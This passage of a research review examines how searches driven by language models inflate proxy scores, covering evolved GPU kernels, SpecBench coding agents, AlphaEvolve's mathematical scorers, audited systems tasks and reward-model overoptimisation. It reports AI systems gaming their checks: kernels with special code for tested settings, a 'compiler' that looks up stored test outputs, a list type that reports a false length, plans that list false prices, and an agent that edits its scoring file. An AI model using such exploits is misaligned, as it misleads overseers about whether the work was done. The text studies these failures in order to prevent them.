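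Gallego takes this last result as proof that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. But the other two models moved the opposite way on the same task. Opus's kernel gave wrong answers with the leak, but without it ran 2.29 times as fast as the seed. Gemini's went from 0.54 to 2.17 times the seed's speed. With only one search in each condition, any of these changes could be due to chance. The special code disappeared in all four cases, which is better evidence of what the leak did.

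Keeping the held-out settings secret is not enough if a model can guess them. After the removal, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the held-out case in one hashing task, because its width was a standard one that anyone familiar with the field would expect. This did no harm because GPT-5.5 had tuned the code for every width. Gallego advises choosing a held-out setting that is not on any short public list. In two grid simulations, held-out widths of 192 and 1,536 exposed kernels with special code for powers of two such as 256 and 1,024.

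### How far feedback can inflate a score

Gallego also derives a limit on how much a search can inflate its score by reusing a test. Suppose the N test instances are independent random draws from the cases that matter, and the score on one instance can vary over a range B. Let k be the total number of bits of feedback the search receives. A loop that reveals only whether each candidate beat the incumbent gives one bit per round.

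Each proposal depends on the feedback so far. With k yes-or-no answers, the search can therefore reach at most 2^(k+1) different candidates, and that set is fixed before anyone draws the test instances. For each candidate in the set, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score on the test exceeds its true average by a given amount. Adding up these chances over the whole set shows that, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's score is too high by more than

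r = B · √(((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

For large k, this grows in proportion to √(k/N). Ten rounds of one-bit feedback give a set of 2,048 candidates, so the guarantee is as weak as if the search had scored 2,048 unrelated candidates and picked the best.

With those ten bits, three test instances and β = 0.05, r is 1.33B, which is more than the whole range of the score, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B takes about 530 instances. Gallego's loop gave the models far more feedback, including three precise timings per round. At 64 bits per timing, ten rounds give 1,920 bits, and reducing r to 0.1B would take about 67,000 instances.

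A second theorem shows that inflation of this order is possible. It assumes that a program can sort test instances into m groups that are equally common in use, and can do better by σ on the groups it favours while doing worse by σ on others. The search pairs up the groups. For each pair, it tests whether a program that favours the first group over the second does better than a neutral program. The result shows which of the two groups is more common in the test.

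The final program favours whichever group in each pair is more common in the test. This raises its score but not its true average, because the groups are equally common in use. If a test of 48 instances contains five from one group and three from the other, that pair adds 2σ/48 to the score. When m is no more than a quarter of N, the score is too high by at least (σ/8) · √(m/N) on average. The search has used only m/2 bits of feedback, so the inflation is again of order √(k/N).

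With 48 instances, 12 groups and σ equal to half the range, six comparisons inflate the score by an average of at least 3 points out of 100. In Gallego's simulations, the inflation was about 14 points.

This theorem shows what a search designed to exploit the test could do, and an ordinary search may exploit it much less. The kernel experiment also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because the three tested configurations were a fixed list rather than random draws. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that 30 per cent of wins would fail.

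Gallego also proves that a program gains almost nothing by naming particular settings if the settings come from a very large range. With about 100,000 equally likely problem sizes, 2,048 test instances and 128 named sizes, the inflation is at most 0.018σ. The proof does not cover programs that treat whole ranges of sizes differently, or kernels such as Gemini's for the bucket task, which depended on how the data were spread.

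### Limits of the kernel experiment

Gallego worked alone and ran everything on one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro. Most combinations of task and model had only one search, and every task had one held-out configuration. The 53 wins are not independent, because the three models had the same tasks. Even if they were, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20 to 44 per cent.

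The rate also depends on how much the held-out configuration differs from the others. Gallego chose many of these configurations to break particular shortcuts, so the 30 per cent rate does not predict the rate in ordinary use. Passing is also weak evidence that a kernel is reliable, since it may still fail in another new configuration.

Some of the slowdowns may be measurement error. Gallego's earlier paper on the scientific tasks, *Metal-Sci* (2026), notes that a kernel's measured speed can shift considerably between sessions as the chip's temperature and cache contents change. Comparing each kernel with the seed in the same session reduces this error, but a kernel with a held-out speed-up of 0.94 or 0.95 may still be as fast as the seed. Measurement error is much less likely to explain the sumcheck result, where a more than eightfold gain disappeared.

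Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches on the cryptography tasks. One search again produced a kernel that transferred to the held-out configuration. The new sumcheck kernel had no branch for d = 2, but Opus had tuned the arithmetic for the tested prime and left the code for the other prime unchanged. The kernel's speed-up was 5.3 in the tests and 0.89, a slowdown, in the held-out configuration. On carry-less multiplication, the second search found nothing faster than the seed.

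### Whether more search widens the gap

In three of the failed searches, Gallego later ran every incumbent on the held-out configuration. The scores on the tested cases and the held-out configuration moved together until a kernel tuned to the tested cases became the incumbent. After that, the score on the tested cases kept rising, while on the held-out configuration the incumbents either scored below the seed or gave wrong output. These searches were chosen as examples, so they do not show how common the pattern is. In Hu and Tang's searches for better instructions, which kept reusing the same small set of test items, scores on those items also drifted further above held-out accuracy.

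*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied the question on a larger scale. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs on their own, built 30 pieces of software ranging from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, separate visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test might need all three in one query. The gap between visible and hidden performance is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

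Zhao and colleagues tracked this gap step by step under three search strategies. The typical gap grew later in the search with AIDE, which branches out from its best candidates, and with a simple loop that keeps revising its latest version. It stayed roughly flat with the third strategy, which also revises a single version but returns the best one it has seen. The largest gaps persisted throughout and often grew. More search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, but these results do not show that the gap grows steadily with the number of steps.

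One run shows how selection can discard the better program. An agent building a C compiler first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" returned the stored result for each test program. AIDE chose this version, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

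Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked alone but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but some of it may only reflect how hard it is to make features work together.

They checked this by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the tests required it. But the compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gap barely changed for several other programs.

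Program size had a clearer effect than search length. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only part of the variation. The number of feature combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so as features are added, a visible test suite with one test per feature covers a smaller share of the ways people will use the program.

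## Mathematical constructions and other programs scored by automatic checkers

Some evolved GPU kernels passed every test in the search and then failed on an input nobody had tried. Mathematical constructions avoid this problem because they don't take inputs. A packing of 26 circles in a square, for example, is one list of positions and sizes, and a short program can check all of it. Searches for such constructions still produce exploits, mostly because of how people write the check.

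### What AlphaEvolve evolves and what the scorer checks

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, much as in the kernel searches, a language model rewrites programs and a scorer supplied by the user rates them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity.

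In the standard set-up, each evolved program searches for the object instead of writing it down directly. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of objects. The resulting programs are often hard to interpret, but this doesn't make the result less reliable, because the scorer can check the object regardless of how the program found it.

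For circles in a square of side 1, let circle i have centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a positive radius rᵢ. The packing is valid if

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair of circles.

Checking a packing of 26 circles in a square takes 104 comparisons with the sides of the square and 325 comparisons between circles. If all of them hold, the packing is valid, and no change in temperature or orbit can make it invalid. The optimiser's curse also disappears because an exact score contains no random error, so even the best of a million valid packings is exactly as good as its score.

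Difference bases are even easier to check, because they contain only whole numbers. A difference basis for n is a set of integers in which every number from 1 to n is the difference between two members. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for n = 6. Mathematicians try to minimize the square of the set's size divided by n. This is 16/6, or about 2.67, for the example above, and 2.6571 for the best earlier construction, which has 128 members and n = 6,166. AlphaEvolve reached 2.6390, but only after the researchers had shown it code that generates a known family of such sets.

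AlphaEvolve also improved the best known kissing number (the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping) in 11 dimensions, from 592 to 593. But on most of the 67 problems it only matched the best known result, and on some it did worse. Georgiev and colleagues add that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

### Exploits of rounding and sampling

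A mathematical condition may be exact, but a computer often checks an approximation to it. The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried shows how much this matters. It asks for a non-negative function f that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

min over t from 0 to 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ f(x) dx)²

Mathematicians had already found a function that scores 0.37 and proved that none can score more than 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. Such estimates can be badly wrong if the function is jagged enough. Every attempt eventually produced a very jagged function that exploited this error and got an impossibly high score.

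These scores were easy to reject because they broke a proved limit, just as some GPU kernels were easy to reject because their reported speeds exceeded what the hardware allows. A smaller exploit that scored 0.39, for example, would have looked like a new record.

Georgiev and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, but they say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. This would remove the source of error. If the steps have width h and heights a₁, a₂, and so on, the integral of f is exactly h · Σ aᵢ. The upper integral at a shift of t = kh is exactly h · Σ aᵢ aᵢ₊ₖ, and it is linear between such shifts. If 1 is a multiple of h, the minimum must lie at one of these shifts, so the scorer can find it by computing finitely many sums. The same restriction worked in several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds. It also makes the search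 space smaller, as restricting the search to wire antennas did for the ST5 group.

Other exploits arose because the scorer checked a condition at too few points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. Georgiev and colleagues call a scorer with such gaps a "leaky verifier". For one problem, they tried both a fast, leaky scorer that used rounded decimals and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a sphere-packing density problem, they had to use exact fractions and extra digits.

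A small tolerance can matter when records are close. A scorer might let circles overlap or stick out of the square by up to a millionth, to allow for rounding. Shrinking every radius by a millionth makes any accepted packing valid, but with 26 circles it reduces the sum of the radii by 26 millionths. If a new record beats the old one by less than this, its whole lead may come from the tolerance. Real improvements can be that small. In a problem posed by Paul Erdős about overlapping functions, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound by about three millionths.

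For the kissing number, the scorer added up the overlaps between spheres, and a valid arrangement needed a total of zero. Rounding often makes an exact zero unattainable, so the researchers accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰. When the total is that small, simple mathematical results can be used to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The tolerance is safe because the final claim depends on this conversion, not on the rounded score.

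### When the program must work for every size

Georgiev and colleagues sometimes wanted a general rule instead of a single object. One problem was to build a small set of points containing a line in every direction, in a finite space whose size depends on a prime number p. They scored each program by the average size of the sets it built for many large values of p.

Like the tests of a GPU kernel, this scorer covers only a sample of cases, so success on the tested primes doesn't prove that the rule works for all primes. The researchers used proofs to cover the rest. For sets in three dimensions, a second system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the set's size and proved it correct. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In four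 dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand.

Another problem is to slide n thin triangles over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. One evolved program worked for any n, but its results got suddenly worse when n was just above a power of two, such as 33 or 65. The score was an average over many values of n, so it did not reveal these jumps. The researchers noticed them in a plot and asked AlphaEvolve to fix them.

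### Reviewing the scorer before the search

A designer can also look for a scorer's faults before the search starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a three-month study of 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, provides the most direct evidence on how well this works. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems and published several papers from the results.

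Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern" in these experiments but don't count how many it affected. One participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating".

Another participant's scorer measured the length of a list, and AlphaEvolve created a new type of list that defined length differently. Python, the language of these programs, lets the author of a new type decide what the length function returns for it. For example, a program could return ten valid points in a list whose length function returns a thousand. If the scorer checks every point for validity and then calls the length function to count them, it will record a thousand valid points.

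AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scorer, but that protection didn't help here because the scorer ran code supplied by the candidate. The mathematical condition may have been complete, but the check also relied on the output being an ordinary list. A scorer can avoid this particular trick by copying the output into an ordinary list of numbers before measuring anything.

To catch such faults early, the AlphaEvolve team added a "critique agent", a language model that reviews each experiment before it starts. Its instructions describe exploits the team had already seen. Users could also run the scorer on a trial program and check the result before starting a search that might last for days.

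Bäuerle and colleagues found the critique agent effective at identifying common exploits, and users said it helped them find flaws in their scorers faster. New exploits still commonly appeared during the searches, as one would expect when a reviewer works from a list of past exploits. Such a reviewer may recognise that a scorer checks too few points, but it is less likely to think of a list that reports a false length unless someone has seen that exploit before.

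The evidence is also weak. Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve, and they relied mainly on interviews and messages. They did not compare experiments with and without the critique agent, and they acknowledge that evidence that their tools work is limited. The study supports reviewing a scorer in advance as a low-effort way to remove familiar faults, but it does not estimate how many faults remain.

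The mathematicians found the remaining faults in the scorer by running the search. They often ran a short experiment, looked at the results, changed the scorer and started again, and they kept runs of several days for later versions. They seldom read the evolved programs, which could exceed a thousand lines, and instead looked at the constructions or at pictures of them.

### An audit of five scorers

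Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited five scorers after the searches had finished. They had logs from 600 runs, in which three evolutionary methods each made 40 attempts at each of five tasks. The two geometric tasks were packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle.

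The other three tasks came from computer systems. The first was to schedule 300 database transactions for high throughput. The second, called Cloudcast, was to plan a cheap way to copy data to several places over a cloud network. The third, called PRISM, was to schedule requests to a language model. Oved and colleagues checked directly whether the best program from each run had done the whole job.

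| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | a schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | a plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | a plan with a false price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | a program that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

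The geometric tasks served as controls. Their scorers check that the output is valid, so a program that skips part of the task gets no credit. For example, the scorer for the Heilbronn problem rejects any answer that places a point outside the triangle.

Only 2.5 per cent of the transaction-scheduling runs ended with the exploit, but users of these systems normally make many runs and keep the best result. At that rate, 40 runs have a 64 per cent chance of producing the exploit at least once. The exploit scored 21,277, while the best valid schedules scored about 4,400, so if even one run produced it, users would keep it as the best result. The exploit also spread quickly within a run, and in the worst case the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

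The exploit also distorted a comparison between search methods. AdaEvolve appeared to produce schedules five times as good as those from independent sampling, in which a language model writes each program from scratch. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, its advantage fell to 2 per cent.

In a repeat of the three systems tasks with a different language model, none of the 118 winning schedules checked left out a transaction. The scorer had the same fault, but these searches did not find it. The absence of flawed winners is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is sound.

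### Why running Cloudcast again gave the same false price

Some of the faulty programs were easy to catch by rerunning them and counting what they delivered. This did not work for the Cloudcast plans with false prices, because they delivered all the data. The simulator miscalculated their cost because it took the prices from each plan's own description of the network links it used, instead of from the network it had given the program.

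Suppose that sending a gigabyte over some link costs 9 cents, but the plan lists the price as 1 cent. For 100 gigabytes, the simulator calculates a cost of $1 instead of $9. Running the program again gives the same result, because it produces the same plan with the same false price. Oved and colleagues found the error only by comparing the network described in the plan with the original. A better simulator would look up every price in its own copy of the network, so that the program could choose the route but not the price.

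The faults in the systems tasks could have been avoided while still using a proxy. One line of code can fully check whether a schedule contains all 300 transactions, but the scorer did not include it. Oved and colleagues recommend recording how much of the task each candidate completes during every search, which would have made most of their audit unnecessary.

Even a repaired Cloudcast scorer would be less trustworthy than the circle-packing scorer. It could confirm that the plan delivers all the data and that the listed prices add up, but not that the real network will behave as the simulator predicts. The same problem arose with simulated robots. A user can trust the part of the score that the program fully verifies, but still has to test the rest in use.

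### A perfect security score for insecure code

Some requirements have no complete check. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved the scaffold of a coding agent, meaning the instructions, tools and control program around a language model. The agent had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. For each of 30 tasks, a set of tests checked whether the code worked, and an attack program checked whether it still contained a known security hole.

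The original scaffold produced code that passed both checks on 46.7 per cent of the tasks. In one version of the search, the language model that rewrote the scaffold could read the scorer's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new scaffold that passed at least as many functional tests as before. This search reached 100 per cent on both checks, but Yu and colleagues inspected the code the winning agent wrote and found that it was not secure.

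The scaffold had not tampered with the scorer. Each evaluation ran in an isolated container, and the system restored the scoring files after every change. When the researchers removed these protections in a separate test, the agent edited the scoring file and also got 100 per cent. Both failures produce the same score, but locking the files prevents only the second.

Yu and colleagues blame the first on accepting scaffolds by their results on the same tasks used in the search, and they recommend judging security on held-out tasks. Their own method scored 86.7 per cent on new tasks with familiar types of fault and 66.7 per cent on tasks with unfamiliar ones, compared with 50.0 and 36.7 per cent for the original scaffold. These figures are much better evidence than a perfect score on the search tasks, but they still come from attack programs of the same kind. Code is secure only if every attack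 fails, so blocking one known attack tests only part of what security requires, whereas checking all 325 pairs of circles covers everything the packing has to satisfy.

### A valid construction can answer the wrong question

A complete check confirms that an object meets the stated conditions, but those conditions may be wrong, and the object may not settle the mathematician's question.

The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. The best known upper limit is 868, and no arrangement of spheres can lower it. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists among AlphaEvolve's successes an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The arrangement shows that its number of tiles is enough, but a separate proof is needed to show that fewer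 tiles are not enough.

In the problem of overlapping triangles, AlphaEvolve soon found better arrangements than a well-known construction for particular values of n, the number of triangles. Mathematicians mainly want to know how fast the smallest possible area shrinks as n grows, and good arrangements of 64 triangles provide little evidence about that. When Georgiev and colleagues asked for programs that worked for any n, the first ones did worse than the known construction, especially for large n.

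Researchers may also change the stated conditions to suit the search. One mathematician studied by Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search almost no guidance, so the team discussed giving credit for cutting most of the edges. The mathematician warned that cutting 99 per cent of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the team suggested penalising missed edges heavily enough that complete solutions would still rank first. Partial credit makes the score a proxy again, so the winning solution must be checked separately for missed edges.

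## Language model outputs and policies optimised against reward models

No program can fully check whether a summary is helpful or a piece of advice is sound. Developers of language models therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to those choices, and optimise the language model for high scores from the reward model. As with the predictors of protein brightness, this search can find answers that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

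### Reward models and best-of-n

A reward model is usually a language model with an added output that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where r is the reward model's score. If a scores 1 higher than b, people should prefer it 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

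The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the user sees only the highest-scoring of n answers to a prompt. The language model does not change, but the whole procedure is a new policy that gives some answers more often than before. KL divergence measures how far it has moved:

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and π(y) is its probability after optimisation. For best-of-n,

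KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

If all possible answers are ranked by score, a single random answer's position u in the ranking is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best of n random answers falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its position is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the single-answer distribution is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

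Choosing the best of n sampled answers shifts a model's output distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats of KL divergence, which is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this formula as exact. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives it as an upper bound, because the derivation assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, even unlimited sampling shifts the distribution by only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

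### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Measuring overoptimisation requires trusted judgements of very many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

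They used two methods of optimisation, best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score by

d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

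where α and β depend on the method and the proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The table works through an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
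| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks near n = 148 and returns to its starting value near n = 24 million. The decline is slow because d grows slowly with n. Sampling nearly seven times the optimal number of candidates reduces the gain by only 5 per cent from its maximum.

With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d = 20, a KL divergence of about 400 nats. In practice the coefficients differ between the two methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain or loss. They concluded that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing how strongly different methods optimise. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

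In the earlier model with normally distributed error, more search always helped, so such random error does not explain the decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was fitted to. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

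Collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model during training should raise the gold score. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, and α and β stay the same in each round, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an increase of βd · log k. In the invented case, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 20 from 5 to 12. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

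The experiment measured the disagreement between two reward models. It could not detect differences between the gold model's preferences and what people want, or cases where people choose an answer that only looks right.

### Later fits, and the amount of preference data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, instead of using a gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may have no special significance.

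Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a developer to optimise. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average true reward can rise by no more than

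σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a particular prompt. Moving further from the original policy helps only until K reaches the second term, because the data contain no information about answers that nobody compared.

If p is 0.01, the second term is 7.6 nats with 100,000 comparisons, which corresponds to about 5,400 candidates in best-of-n. With a million comparisons, the number of candidates rises to about 54,000. Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes close to the limit, but its useful K grows with log(p√(2M)). By this more cautious estimate, ten times as much data justifies only about three times as many candidates.

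One test of the predicted effect of data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The result for each proxy was the highest gold score reached with any number of candidates up to 8,192. As the amount of data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, this score rose almost linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about as well. Either way, returns diminish quickly, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The test involved no human preferences and no policy trained by reinforcement learning.

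### Curves that do not rise and fall

The true reward need not peak as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline.

A simple model produces all four patterns. Suppose that an answer is good if its proxy score is in the upper half but not in the top 1 per cent. The highest-scoring of n candidates is then good with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, which rises from 0.49 for one candidate to 0.93 for six, then falls to 0.37 for a hundred. If the top 1 per cent are also good, the probability is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which rises with n. If only the lower half are good, it is 0.5ⁿ, which falls with n. If the lower half and the top 1 per cent are good, it falls from 0.51 for one candidate to 0.07 for six, then rises to 0.63 for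 a hundred.

The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it cannot for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the good answers are those with proxy scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent. The probability that the selected answer is good then rises to 0.61 at three candidates, falls to 0.05 at fifty and reaches 0.99 at 5,000. The theorem needs a further condition on how true quality varies with the proxy score.

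A developer can choose n, the number of candidates in best-of-n selection, by finding the single point where the expected true reward stops rising. This point is calculated from one sample of answers scored with both the proxy and a more trusted measure, such as a larger reward model. The same data can be used to tune λ in a softer form of selection, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ · score). In one test, the proxy was wrong only for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. From about 50 candidates upwards, tuned soft selection gave 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n. Tuning requires some measurements of the true reward, and a small sample may contain none of the rare answers that cause the loss of true reward.

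The decline also occurs on tasks with definite answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose and then fell as n grew. Accuracy kept rising over the same range with the paper's own selection method, which treats high scores more cautiously.

### Selection, prompts and weights

A developer can also optimise a language model's instructions against a reward model, as Hu and Tang's loops did against test items. Wahi shows why ranking selection, prompts and weights by how far each can move the policy does not identify the most dangerous one. Wahi uses small calculations and reports no new experiments on language models.

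Suppose three answers are equally likely and equally worthless, and a proxy overrates the second answer by 1. One policy changes their probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280 from the original distribution. Another changes them to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, a KL divergence of only 0.013. The proxy overrates the first policy by 0.15 on average and the second policy by 0.4, because the second policy, although it moved less, moved towards the overrated answer.

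Limiting how far a policy moves still gives some protection. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width B, moving the policy by a given KL divergence changes the average error by at most B · √(KL/2). In the example above, this bound is 0.08 for the second policy, and the actual change was 0.07. At 4 nats, where the invented curve peaked, the bound is 1.4B, which is uninformative because the average error can't change by more than B.

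Wahi's larger example has five possible answers and a starting true reward of 0.31. It represents training the weights by a policy that can assign any probabilities to the answers, with a penalty on KL divergence, and prompts by a family of policies with one adjustable setting. The table gives the true reward at the end of each method's range, for a proxy that overrates two rare answers and for one that overrates the most common answer.

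| Method | Rare answers overrated | Common answer overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompts | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the first proxy, best-of-n reached 0.68 at eight candidates and then collapsed. Prompts did best with this proxy because their one setting could not concentrate the outputs on the worst answer. This limit didn't help with the second proxy, because the overrated answer was already common. The final values also depend on how far Wahi let each method go, so they can't be used to rank the methods in general.

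If one set of policies contains another, the worst policy in the larger set is at least as bad as the worst in the smaller one. So if training a model's weights could reproduce everything that prompts can do, the worst case from training would be at least as bad as the worst case from prompting. A developer would have to show that training can do this for the particular model, and a search may never find the worst case.

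The methods also differ in how easily people can inspect the result. Best-of-n can return only answers that the language model already produces, so it needs many draws to find a rare exploit. A prompt change is easy to read and undo, but even a short one can affect every later answer. Wahi cites a production system in which a changed prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Changes to weights also affect every later answer, and people can't read them directly.

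### Errors that do no harm

Not every error in a reward model makes the trained policy worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradients, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest case, where learning about one answer has no direct effect on the others, training pushes up each answer at a rate proportional to

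π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

An answer that already has a high probability can therefore gain more probability than a better but rarer one. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the push is 0.014 for the best answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1 would help by removing this obstacle.

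Other errors are harmless. If an answer's incorrect score is below the starting average, training generally doesn't make that answer more likely. An error also has little effect if the original policy almost never gives the answer, though the probability that the proof allows for such errors shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Best-of-n offers no such protection once n is large enough to draw the answer.

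Harmful reward errors include giving a bad answer the highest score and giving a common bad answer a middling score, which can slow learning. Partial credit can introduce the second error. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints, such as starting an answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half marks for each sometimes taught the model only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both constraints could teach it both, though half marks worked better in some other cases.

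Their theory assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt, so they also tested it on real language models. They trained four models against 13 reward models and compared the gains with each reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to the theory usually made accuracy a better predictor of the gains, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer therefore cannot reliably choose a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs.

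### KL penalties and heavy-tailed error

The standard precaution in reinforcement learning is to maximise

average score − λ · KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It allowed a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

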